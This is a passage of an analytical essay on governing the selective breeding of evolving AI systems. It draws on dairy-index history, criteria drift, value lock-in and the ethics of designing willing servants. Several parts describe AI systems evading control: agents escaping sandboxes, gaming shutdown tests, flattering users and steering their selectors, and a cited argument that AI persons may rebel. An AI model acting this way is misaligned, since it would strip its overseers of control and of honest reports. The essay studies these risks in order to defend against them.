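According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three scientists make a stricter recommendation, that centralized human control of AI reproduction be "absolute and complete", because they argue that partial control selects for evasion. But partial control can still help. If defenders in the earlier example deleted 60% of the hidden copies each month instead of half, the survivors could no longer replace the losses, and the hidden population would shrink by a fifth every month. This would still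 fail if the copies kept evolving better ways to hide.

### Gates on reproduction in 2026

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception does not pay. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They would assess five properties of an AI system:

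- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, users or markets favor some versions over others
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside resources

The assessment covers the whole system around a model, because an agent can evolve while its model stays the same. Testing the model alone would reveal little about how the agent might evolve.

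Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. Release would depend on conditions such as those below. Rana and Singh do not say how high a system must score on the five properties before these conditions apply.

| Condition for release | What it would control | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot acquire cloud computing by themselves | Copies that obtain their own hardware | An agent uses a stolen account |
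| Agents cannot deploy themselves unsupervised | New versions that nobody approved | A person approves versions without checking them |
| Every variant has a digital signature that people can revoke | Unauthorized or withdrawn versions | Some computers run unsigned programs |
| Agents run in sandboxes | Access to other systems | The sandbox has an unnoticed connection |
| An independent system logs high-risk actions | Hidden attempts to copy or escape | Nobody reads the log in time |
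| Agents pass shutdown tests set in advance, including in unfamiliar conditions | Resistance to being switched off | An agent recognizes the test |

The sandbox failure has already happened, when OpenAI's agents found the shared software registry in the summer of 2026.

Existing rules address only part of the problem. According to Rana and Singh, frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST focus mainly on a system's intended use, its abilities, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. These frameworks do not by themselves identify when a system becomes a population of lasting, changeable agents that selection can act on.

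Partial records of descent exist for models in public repositories. The newsletter writer manlius notes that people can reconstruct how these models derive from one another, including through fine-tuning and merging. Such records could help developers find a faulty model's descendants, but they do not give anyone the power to withdraw them.

Developers who keep a model's weights private already have stronger control over its reproduction, because they decide who can use the model and what can be built from it. They can lose that control if somebody steals the weights, and they give it up if they publish them. A later rule could restrict new releases and require companies to stop running certain models, but it could not recall every copy people had already downloaded.

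## Revising the criterion and telling revision from drift

Selectors who control every copy of their systems can still discover that they have been breeding for the wrong thing. They then have to change the criterion, and they need to distinguish deliberate changes from unintended ones. American dairy breeders have been revising a shared criterion for more than fifty years, and official records show what went wrong and how much each revision helped.

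### Fifty years of the US dairy index

In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture began ranking bulls by a single dollar figure, based on how much milk and fat their daughters produced. Breeders had been selecting for milk long before that, and cows had become harder to get pregnant. Between 1960 and 2000, the average time from calving to the next pregnancy rose by 37 days among Holsteins, the main American dairy breed. In *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs*, Norman, Guinan and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the increase to selection for milk, which makes that part a correlated response.

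VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, reports that inherited changes in dairy cows from 1990 to 2000 raised milk yield by 1,092 kg and lowered the pregnancy rate by one percentage point. They also made udder health, which breeders judge by the number of body cells in the milk, very slightly worse. Nobody wanted less fertile cows, but breeders in 1990 had no calculations of which bulls had fertile daughters.

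USDA added length of productive life and udder health to the index in 1994, body shape in 2000, and fertility and ease of calving in 2003. It added resistance to six diseases in 2018 and feed efficiency in 2021. The table shows each trait group's weight as a percentage of the total.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life | Udder health | Fertility | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
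| 1971 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003 | 55 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| 2010 | 35 | 22 | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 2025 | 39 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 39 |

The weight on a trait can shrink even when breeders care about the trait as much as before. Until 2018, for example, the weight on udder health included the cost of treating infected udders, which the index now counts under disease.

The latest revision took effect in April 2025. In *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, USDA (2025) explains that butterfat had averaged $2.88 a pound since 2021, above the $2.10 it had forecast, while protein had sold for less than expected. It therefore raised the weight on fat and lowered the weight on protein. The index was still meant to predict a cow's lifetime profit. Young Holstein bulls also kept almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.992 between the old and new scores. The correlation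 for the 1994 revision was 0.888.

Fertility has partly recovered. The average time between calvings for Holsteins peaked at 423 days in 2005 and 2006, according to an earlier edition of the fertility report by Norman, Walton and Dürr, and was down to 397 days by 2019. The share of inseminations that led to pregnancy rose from 30% in 2010 to 36% in 2020. Better management explains some of the improvement, since many farmers now use hormones to time insemination. Among Jerseys, though, the time between calvings rose from 388 days in 2013 to 400 in 2019.

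Until recently, the official figures suggested that breeding had contributed nothing to the recovery. They showed the inherited pregnancy rate as flat or falling, even though it had been in the index since 2003. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) traces this to the faulty assumption that every farm started breeding cows 50 days after they calved. Many farmers now choose to wait longer, and the calculation counted some of that delay as an effect of the cows' genes.

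The council corrected the calculation in August 2026, and the inherited trend turned upward. Its guide *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) says this "does not mean biology has suddenly improved". Selectors who had trusted the old trend might have abandoned a revision that was working.

Adding a trait to a criterion may also do no more than stop that trait from getting worse. Before the 2026 correction, USDA expected selection on the 2025 index to lower the inherited pregnancy rate by 0.2 percentage points per decade. The index rewards a higher rate, but selecting for milk and other traits pushes it down. USDA also expected conception rates, a closely related measure, to rise by about two points.

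### Why criteria move

Prices are an obvious reason to revise a criterion. Another is that people often find out what they want only when they see what they have. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write rules for grading a language model's output. People needed rules to grade outputs, but grading changed their idea of what the rules should be. The paper calls this criteria drift. Some of the rules depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them beforehand.

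Suppose a grader is scoring medical answers for accuracy. At the thirtieth answer, the grader realizes that an accurate answer is of little use if it puts the urgent warning last, and starts to mark such answers down. This is a better standard, but the first 29 answers passed or failed under the old one. If selectors use these scores to decide which candidates to breed from, some candidates will survive only because someone graded them early. The remedy is to write down the new rule and regrade every answer.

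Later work encourages the discovery of new criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026), for example, derives criteria from comparing solutions that differ. But a criterion can also change while its wording stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this semantic drift and describes several ways it happens. A model may learn to satisfy the wording of a rule without meeting its purpose, or the AI system that applies the rule may change during training. The survey proposes regrading a fixed set of answers to check whether the grades change.

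The opposite failure is to revise a criterion without changing how it is applied. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, so an AI judge should have reversed its verdicts. It did so for only 16.8% of answers from Google's Gemma model and 32.2% of answers from Meta's LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked the results by hand, some of the failures may come from clumsy wording. Even so, selectors cannot assume that an automated judge will apply a revised criterion correctly.

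*RubricArmor* (2026) gives a reviewing model the same answer graded under the old and new criteria, with reasons for each verdict. The model approves a change only if the new criteria catch the fault that prompted it and don't exclude valid answers. A changed verdict alone is not enough, because it could have changed for the wrong reason.

### When the systems shape the selectors

Dairy breeders' tastes came partly from cattle shows, where they learned from childhood to admire big cows. The index has penalized size since 2000, because the extra feed a big cow eats costs more than her extra beef is worth. People who select AI systems may acquire their tastes from the systems. If they use one generation every day and come to like its manner, they may write that preference into the criterion for the next.

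In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind cite experiments in which AI changed people's views. For example, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own opinions on policy. The researchers then model what could happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant.

Each person in the model has a set of values, and the assistant keeps a running estimate of them. Circumstances gradually change which values work best. Experience pulls people toward the values that suit present conditions, while the assistant pulls them back toward its estimate, which is always somewhat out of date. Under steady change, the person's values lag behind conditions by

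(α + λ) / (λ × w)

steps of the simulation. Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the person, λ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that it could also be seen as a kind of AI influence.

The table uses their default of 0.05 for w. The last column, derived from the same equations, shows how long the remaining gap takes to halve late in the recovery from a sudden change.

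| Assistant | Lag under steady change | Time for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| Weak influence (α = 0.1), slow updates (λ = 0.1) | 40 steps | 32 steps |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5), slow updates (λ = 0.1) | 120 steps | 89 steps |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5), fast updates (λ = 0.5) | 40 steps | 28 steps |

People in this situation may not notice anything wrong. The gap between a person and the assistant depends only on how fast conditions change and how fast the assistant updates, so a more influential assistant seems no more out of date. With the model's default settings, the gap is so small that people would keep using the assistant 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant makes the trap worse by hiding part of the gap.

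One simulation applied a large, sudden change to two populations, one with weakly influential assistants and one with strongly influential ones. The first population recovered quickly. The second was still badly adapted when the run ended, about 120 steps after the change, and its people were still relying heavily on their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. In the simplest version of their equations, though, people always catch up eventually, so the lock-in is very slow adaptation rather than a permanent halt.

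The model also assumes that values suited to present conditions are better. This is often untrue, as when a society becomes crueler and people are right to keep their older values. Tomašev and colleagues say that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but their measure of success does not reward it. The model's useful result for selectors is narrower. Agreement between people and their AI systems is poor evidence that either has good values, because each may have been following the other.

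### Four marks of a revision

By definition, nobody chooses value drift, but selectors may disagree about whether they chose a change or merely got used to it. Four marks can help them decide. A change to the criterion is more likely to be a revision if

- the selectors decided on it before anyone bred the systems that benefit from it
- they followed a procedure that they had stated beforehand
- they recorded their reasons at the time
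- they can undo it.

Deciding the rule early keeps existing systems from influencing it in their favor. A stated procedure keeps selectors from treating a habit as a decision, and recording the reasons lets others check later whether the facts behind them were right. If all of these safeguards fail, being able to undo a change limits the damage.

The dairy index provides a test of these marks. The loss of fertility before 2003 has none of the first three, since nobody decided on it. The 2026 correction does well against the marks. The council's researchers first documented the old system and the odd results that had prompted the review, then tried the new calculation on seven consecutive rounds of evaluations. Interbull, an international body, validated it before the council adopted it.

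The 2025 change in weights is a harder case. According to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025*, the council's board approved the new weights on December 18, 2024, more than three months before they took effect. USDA published its prices and arithmetic, so anyone can reconstruct the old index. But the bulls that gained from the change were already alive, and their owners could have worked out which ones would gain. The revision therefore fails the timing requirement if that requirement is taken literally.

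That failure does not make the revision a case of drift. Bulls cannot argue for a new index, and with a correlation of 0.992, few owners had much to gain by arguing for one. The failure is still a reason to look more closely at who influenced the decision, and it would matter much more if the candidates were AI systems that advised the selectors.

The marks that distinguish revision from drift are also little help in judging whether a change is good. USDA notes that animal welfare may be a goal of society but has no monetary value in the index. Fifty years of orderly revision have improved cows' health mainly where that was profitable. A good change can also lack some of the marks, because selectors who discover a dangerous fault may have to change the criterion at once, without waiting for the usual procedure. They can still record their reasons and confirm or cancel the change afterward.

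### A criterion for helpfulness, revised over three generations

Suppose selectors score AI models for helpfulness, basing 80% of the score on users' approval and 20% on an honesty test. Both traits start at an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.4. The traits have a correlation of −0.5 because users like flattery. The selectors breed from the top 20% and change the weights twice.

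| Generation | Weight on approval | Weight on honesty | Average approval | Average honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| First | 80% | 20% | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Second | 60% | 40% | 59.7 | 49.5 |
| Third | 40% | 60% | 60.7 | 53.7 |

Honesty falls in the first generation even though the criterion rewards it, just as the USDA expected the pregnancy rate to fall. If the selectors had kept the original weights, approval would have reached 66.3 after three generations and honesty would have dropped to 45.3.

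The scores alone do not show whether this was a revision. Suppose an audit after the first generation reveals the loss of honesty. Before anyone trains the second-generation candidates, the selectors publish the finding and vote, under their usual rules, for new weights in the next two generations. They also keep the first-generation models and the old scoring program. This change has all four marks of a revision.

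Now suppose they vote after seeing the second-generation candidates. Model P scores 70 for approval and 50 for honesty, and Model Q scores 58 and 70. P wins by 66.0 to 60.4 under the old weights, but Q wins by 62.8 to 62.0 under the new ones. If an assistant from Q's lineage helped to draft the proposal, the selectors cannot easily tell whether they changed the weights because they value honesty more or because the assistant influenced them in favor of its own lineage. Their reasons may still be good. They could use the old weights for this generation and the new ones from the next, or let people who have not seen the scores decide.

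In another version, nobody votes. The weights on paper stay at 80% and 20%, but the graders have grown used to blunt assistants and now give higher marks for bluntness, which they take for honesty. The results might look much like those in the table. This would still count as drift, even if some people were pleased with the outcome, because nobody decided on the change or recorded a reason for it at the time.

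In the hardest case, selectors who have worked with blunt models for years vote for more honesty, sincerely and by the rules, but mean bluntness. This would pass all four tests. The fixed set of answers that the survey on rubrics recommends could help detect it. The selectors could ask both regular users and people who rarely use the models to grade these old answers for honesty. If regular users now prefer answers they once rejected, and the others do not, the models have probably changed the regular users' taste. The comparison would not show which group is right, but the selectors would know to settle that question before breeding another generation.

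Values can change under directed selection without drifting if people can trace each change to a decision and have some evidence that the systems did not make that decision for them. Whether the procedure for deciding must stay fixed is a separate question.

### Keeping something to select from

A revised criterion has no effect if the candidates no longer differ in the trait it rewards. In the worked example, selecting on honesty alone would raise it by 5.6 points per generation. If earlier selection had reduced the standard deviation of honesty from 10 to 2, the same selection would raise it by only 1.1 points.

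Sampling drift also removes variation. If every generation consists of ten copies, each of a randomly chosen parent, a population keeps an average of 90% of its inherited variation each generation, which leaves about 12% after twenty generations. With forty copies per generation, about 60% would remain after twenty generations.

Selection can keep working for many generations. In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began an experiment at the University of Illinois with 163 ears of a single variety of maize. Over more than a century, he and later breeders there selected separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. The original kernels contained a little under 5% oil. After a hundred generations, kernels in the high-oil line contained about 20%, far more than any of the original ears.

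After 48 generations, the Illinois breeders also took part of each line and began selecting in the opposite direction. The plants responded, so half a century of selection in one direction had not used up the variation needed to reverse it. One reason is that many genes each affect oil content slightly, and selection takes a long time to eliminate their alternative versions. New mutations probably helped too. The low-oil lines had less room to change because oil content cannot fall below zero.

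AI selectors should not count on a similar result. Maize plants mix their genes in every generation, which brings together useful variants from different ancestors. Exact copies of a model don't mix, and when Gilestro repeatedly merged separate lineages, the models' skills collapsed. Selectors therefore have to preserve variation on purpose.

Computer scientists have a method for this called quality-diversity search. One version, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid by their traits and keeps the best one in each square, so a candidate competes only with others like it. In 2015, Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used it to build an archive of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged one of the robot's legs, the robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that still worked, using the archive. The best gait for an undamaged robot might no longer have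 worked, but the archive also held gaits that relied less on that leg.

An archive of AI models could use squares for traits such as bluntness, caution and readiness to defer to users. It should include traits that the current criterion ignores or penalizes. If selectors keep only the models with the highest scores, they will have no unusual models to return to when they revise the criterion. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive was useful for a similar reason, since its best agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

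Separate lineages provide another reserve. In 2010, 30% of inseminations succeeded in Holsteins and 37% in Jerseys, so farmers who wanted more fertile cows could have switched breeds or crossed the two. USDA also publishes indexes for different kinds of farm. The index for grazing herds, which need their cows to calve in the same season, gives the pregnancy rate more than twice the weight that the main index does. Groups of people selecting AI systems by different criteria would likewise preserve different traits, as long as they did not all start from the same few models.

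Old versions are especially valuable because a stored copy of a model's weights restores the whole system, including its values. Dairy breeders could change the index in a few months but needed many years to change the cows. Selectors with an archive can go back to an earlier model in a day. But they lose any skills that later generations gained, and training the old model to catch up may erode the conduct they went back for. They also have to guard every copy they keep, including copies of models they rejected as dangerous.

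## Settling what stays fixed and who decides

Selectors who archive old models and vote on new weights can change almost any part of a breeding program, but they can't change every part at once. If a single vote replaced the criterion, the test and the voters, nobody could tell afterward whether the vote had followed the rules. Directed selection therefore keeps five things fixed, for very different lengths of time.

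| What stays fixed | For how long | How selectors can change it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selection criterion | One round | Vote before the next round's candidates exist | Selectors can pick a winner, then write a rule that fits it |
| The measuring standard, such as a stored set of graded answers | As long as anyone compares generations | Use the old and new standards side by side for a while | A change in scores could come from the systems or from the test |
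| The gate on reproduction | As long as selection continues | Change the conditions for copying while the gate stays closed | Systems spread by whatever helps them spread |
| The identity of the selectors | One term of office | Elect or appoint successors | Rival groups approve different systems |
| The procedure for revising all of these | Until somebody amends it | Follow its own rules for amendment | The most powerful group makes the changes |

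Using two standards side by side works because a stored model does not change. Suppose such a model scores 70 on an old honesty test and 62 on a harder new one. If the next generation scores 65 on the new test, it has probably improved by 3 points. Selectors who never gave the stored model the new test would compare 65 with 70 and conclude that honesty had fallen.

Opening the gate, even for a trial, should require more support than changing the criterion, because selectors may be unable to restore the gate once copies have spread.

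Changing a voting rule also has to be at least as hard as making the changes that the rule restricts. Suppose 100 selectors need 67 votes to change the criterion but only 51 to change the voting rules. Fifty-one selectors can then lower the 67-vote threshold to 51 and change the criterion on their own.

### Does a fixed procedure fix any values?

Supporters of directed selection can say that it fixes a procedure for choosing values and leaves the values open. The United States Constitution works somewhat like this. Americans used its amendment procedure to ban alcohol in 1919 and to lift the ban in 1933. They could also amend the procedure itself. People with opposed values can share such a procedure because the losers may win later. A selector who wants blunt models and one who wants tactful models could both accept a vote in each round of selection.

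But procedures also favor some outcomes. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 smallest, with under 5% of the population, can block it. Such a rule favors whatever is already in place. If 60 of 100 selectors want more weight on honesty and the rules require 67 votes, the old weights stay. If the program had started with the weights those 60 wanted, the other 40 could not have changed them either. So the starting criterion matters a great deal, and someone chose it before the procedure existed.

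Simple majority rule avoids this problem but has another. Suppose three selectors rank three possible priorities:

| Selector | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honesty | Usefulness | Caution |
| B | Usefulness | Caution | Honesty |
| C | Caution | Honesty | Usefulness |

Honesty beats usefulness by two votes to one, usefulness beats caution, and caution beats honesty. If the selectors vote on honesty and usefulness first, honesty wins and then loses to caution. If they start with usefulness and caution, honesty wins in the end. If they start with caution and honesty, usefulness wins. The same selectors with the same values can reach any of the three results, depending on who sets the order of the votes.

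Every procedure also leaves people out. Carlsmith points out that even a democratic process that included everyone alive would involve very few people compared with the number of future agents it affected. The AI systems being bred have no say either. Giving them votes would not make the procedure neutral, because the selectors decide how many copies of each voter exist.

A fixed procedure fixes some values, including the belief that people may decide which minds to copy. Someone who thinks nobody should choose what other minds are like can vote against every criterion, but can get what they want only by abolishing the selectors' power, which would end the procedure and might be impossible to reverse. The procedure's supporters can fairly claim only that it fixes far fewer values than a permanent criterion would.

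### Institutions that could last for millions of years

A procedure for breeding AI could last much longer than any constitution has. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what institutions could do with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It suggests that an institution might do well to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But the methods that would protect a voting procedure could also protect a dictator's values.

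Applying the founders' values to situations they never imagined would be harder than storing the values. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution could instead store a whole AI mind that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. The copy's values would have had no time to drift. The institution could also give several copies the facts in different orders, to see whether the order affected their answers.

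A majority vote among copies would remove most random errors. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, a majority of three would be wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of eleven about 0.03% of the time. But copies of one model share most of their weaknesses, so their errors would often be correlated. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only against drift that is effectively random.

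An institution that feared drift enough could keep its systems away from any argument that might change their values. It could even stop progress in philosophy and technology to prevent new questions from arising. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It expresses more confidence about storing information than about keeping the values of learning systems stable.

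Lock-in can happen gradually, with no single decisive moment. A group that was unsure of its values could start by making society secure for a few decades, then become more certain of its values and less likely to change them over the following centuries. On the paper's definition, a feature of the future is locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply, even if somebody still has the formal power to change it. Selectors could therefore lose the practical ability to revise their criterion while every rule for revising it stayed in force. This makes a written right to amend weak evidence that a procedure is still open, and occasional wins by people who disagree with the current criterion are better evidence.

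The paper acknowledges that the definition has a drawback. It treats a rash decision the same way as one that a thoughtful society has reflected on for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

### Who selects the selectors?

Dissenters can disappear from a group of selectors without anyone expelling them. Suppose six members of a ten-person committee want to breed for caution and four do not. Each year a randomly chosen member retires, and the majority picks a replacement who agrees with it. The expected number of dissenters falls by 10% a year, from 4 to 1.4 after ten years and 0.5 after twenty.

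An outside board could appoint the members instead, but then someone would have to choose who appoints the board. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a single power at the highest level, could enforce the rules, but this would not settle who should run it.

One way to stop the regress is to arrange the appointments in a circle. Voters elect the selectors, courts check the elections, and elected officials appoint the judges. Nobody is at the top, and each group can correct another. This works only while the groups remain fairly independent, and they might lose that independence if they all relied on the same AI assistant for advice.

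Officials could also draw selectors from the public by lottery, which would keep any committee from picking people who agreed with it. But someone would still have to decide who was eligible and what information the selectors received.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a legal system's most basic rule exists because officials accept it and use it to decide what the law is, not because a higher rule authorizes it. A breeding program could rest on acceptance in the same way. Acceptance explains how the chain of higher rules ends in practice, but it does not show that the selectors deserve their power, because people have accepted very unjust arrangements.

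### Lewis on power over later generations

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis thought only an objective moral law could justify such power. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Aircraft, for example, let some people bomb others. Breeding and education also give earlier generations power over later ones.

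Lewis imagined an age in which people could make their descendants whatever they pleased. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have determined how they would use them. Even in that age, only a small minority would hold this power, so the conquest of nature would end in the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young. Lewis argued that traditional teachers believed they were bound by the values they taught, and he compared them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. He thought the new "conditioners" would instead regard values as something they manufactured and treat people as a poultry keeper treats chickens.

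The conditioners would then have no basis for choosing which values to produce. They could not appeal to duty, because they would be deciding whether people should keep a sense of duty. Lewis wrote, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He expected them to fall back on their own impulses, which come from nature, so humanity's final victory over nature would leave nature in control.

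### Carlsmith's reply

In a 2024 essay, "On the abolition of man", Carlsmith accepts that people who align advanced AI could end up in much the same position as Lewis's conditioners. But Carlsmith denies that shaping future values always amounts to tyranny, even if there is no objective moral law.

Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. This is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewriting her brain. Alice would object to having her values changed, but if the boulder is diverted, she never exists.

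Bob is also free, in Carlsmith's view, even though his maker knew what he would choose. He can think for as long as he likes, and nobody threatens or restrains him. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because of the values you would have, you would still be just as able to quit your job.

Carlsmith answers the argument about duty by saying that people can, without confusion, use their present values to judge a change in those values. If they could make themselves love suffering, they could refuse because they now care about joy. This offers another way to stop the regress of selectors. Selectors can examine their procedure by the standards they already have, without first finding someone above them to approve those standards.

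If people declined to choose the future's values, those values would still depend on chance, natural selection and anyone else trying to shape them. Carlsmith sees no reason to think these influences are always better than deliberate choice.

These replies leave Lewis's worry about how few people would decide unresolved. Carlsmith agrees that tyranny is possible without brainwashing, and gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Carlsmith wants any irrevocable choice to wait until civilization is much wiser, and the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. For directed selection, this is an argument for limiting selectors' terms and keeping their decisions reversible.

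The comparison with Bob also fits breeding only in part. Current AI training repeatedly alters an existing system, which might come to have values it wants to keep. If the system has interests that matter morally, altering it could resemble brainwashing Alice. Selecting among finished candidates avoids altering them, but a rejected candidate is like an Alice who already exists when the selectors test and discard her.

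If an existing AI system might matter morally, Carlsmith suggests that changing its values may be justified to stop it from violating other people's basic boundaries, especially if no other safe and peaceful option exists. Once those boundaries are secure, it is much harder to justify changing the system's values to make it an ideal servant.

### Is it wrong to breed minds that want to serve?

The question arises only if AI systems can have moral standing, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. The few philosophers who had discussed such robot servants by 2007 mostly regarded them as slaves. Petersen (2007) disagreed in *The ethics of robot servitude* and defended designing robots that want to serve.

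Petersen's fuller defense, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), uses the example of Labrador retrievers, which people bred to enjoy fetching. Yet a retriever still wants to fetch for itself, and fetching is part of a good life for it. Similarly, an artificial person could take as much pleasure in clean laundry as humans take in a good meal.

Petersen imagines a machine that makes people to order and asks which buttons it would be wrong to press. One button makes a person with ordinary human desires, another a person who loves mathematics, and a third a person who loves helping others. Natural selection might produce people like this in the distant future, and nobody would say they lacked freedom. If the machine made an exact duplicate of one of them, the duplicate should be just as free. Petersen finds no good reason to treat a person made to love doing laundry differently.

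These servants could also change their minds, as Gandhi could decide to fast despite his hunger. Petersen says it would then be wrong to force them to continue. If they still loved doing laundry and the laundry ran out, their makers would have to find them more.

Critics may say such a life is less fulfilling than a sculptor's. Petersen asks who is worse off because of it. If the maker had pressed the sculptor button instead, the laundry lover would not have had a better life, because a different person would have existed. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Petersen accepts that creating the sculptor might be better, but sees nothing wrong with creating both. He admits, though, that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here".

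Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, try to explain what is wrong through the example of a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and offers to shoot itself. The cow is as intelligent as the diners and matters as much as they do, but it values its life less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the people who designed it to think so little of itself. Under their self-respect policy, makers should give any AI with humanlike moral standing a proper sense of its own worth.

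A harder case is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to dive joyfully into the Sun for science. The mission is valuable, and the probe does not consider itself inferior to anyone. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with Second Probe, which grows up among robots, encounters different values and eventually chooses the same mission. The two may end up identical except for their memories, but only Second Probe had a chance to choose otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose a second policy, which requires giving such systems time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

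Bales (2024) also argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen's argument about duplicates is a strong reply to objections that depend only on where a desire came from. It is weaker against the objection about self-respect, because the cow would undervalue itself even if it had evolved naturally.

Giving systems time to explore other values would not solve the problem in a breeding program. Suppose every system had a year to do so, and selectors then copied only those that still wanted to serve. If this tendency were heritable, selection would make each generation more likely to choose service, even though every system had the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for.

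Unlike Petersen's machine, breeding also produces many rejected candidates. If selectors keep the top 20%, they reject four systems for every one they keep. The nonidentity problem is a weaker defense here, because the rejected systems already exist when the selectors decide what to do with them. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) describes parents who have a child only because they plan to kill it painlessly at nine and spend the money on something else. The child might prefer this life to none, but the parents still act wrongly. Selectors could store rejected systems instead of deleting them, though it is unclear whether indefinite storage would be much better for them.

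Makers may also owe their creations more than they owe a stranger. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) compare these duties to a parent's duties to a child.

In the 2025 paper, Schwitzgebel argues that an AI system with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel, even violently, if people treat it badly enough. This conflicts directly with breeding for obedience. A self-respecting soldier might die to save a child but should not die to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death, whereas a fully aligned system would sacrifice itself in either case if people wanted it to.

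An AI system free to change its values could threaten people's control over which systems reproduce. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that such systems would be less useful and more dangerous, and say it might be wise never to create them. Schwitzgebel would also accept creating a safe, aligned system if it were the only way to save humanity.

Selectors could avoid the conflict by breeding only systems without humanlike moral standing, but they may not know which systems those are. Schwitzgebel does not expect anyone to settle the question within twenty years and calls even a century optimistic. He therefore advises against designing AI systems to be safe and aligned unless people know that the systems lack this standing. If selectors followed that advice strictly, they could not breed advanced systems for obedience.

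A less strict response would use Carlsmith's limit when writing the criterion. Selectors could reject systems that attack people or escape, without rewarding eagerness to suffer for small human benefits. They could also keep systems that refuse degrading work. This would remove the worst cases, such as the cow, but not satisfy Schwitzgebel, because the systems would still be unable to resist serious mistreatment.

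### Compared with a ban or open competition

People who doubt that anyone should have this power might prefer to ban new variants of AI systems or to let the systems compete.

| | Directed selection | Ban on new variants | Open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of AI systems | Change as selectors revise the criterion | Stay as they are, unless existing systems change by learning | Change with whatever succeeds |
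| Copying | Needs the selectors' approval | Exact copies at most | Needs no common approval |
| Who decides | The selectors, under a procedure | Whoever enforces the ban | Nobody decides overall |
| Correcting a mistake | Revise the criterion or return to an archived model | Lift the ban or switch systems off | Regain control first |

A ban on new variants is still a choice of values, because it keeps the values of whatever systems exist when it begins, including their faults. It also needs people to enforce it, who would have to decide, for example, whether a security update creates a new variant. But a temporary ban could be useful when selectors cannot agree on a criterion, because it gives them time to argue without breeding a generation that some of them will regret.

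Open competition is the hardest of the three arrangements to leave, even though it may seem to keep the most options open. Nobody can repeal its results by a vote, and anyone who wanted to end it would first have to gain control of systems that reproduce without permission. Selectors, by contrast, could switch to a ban or to open competition next year.
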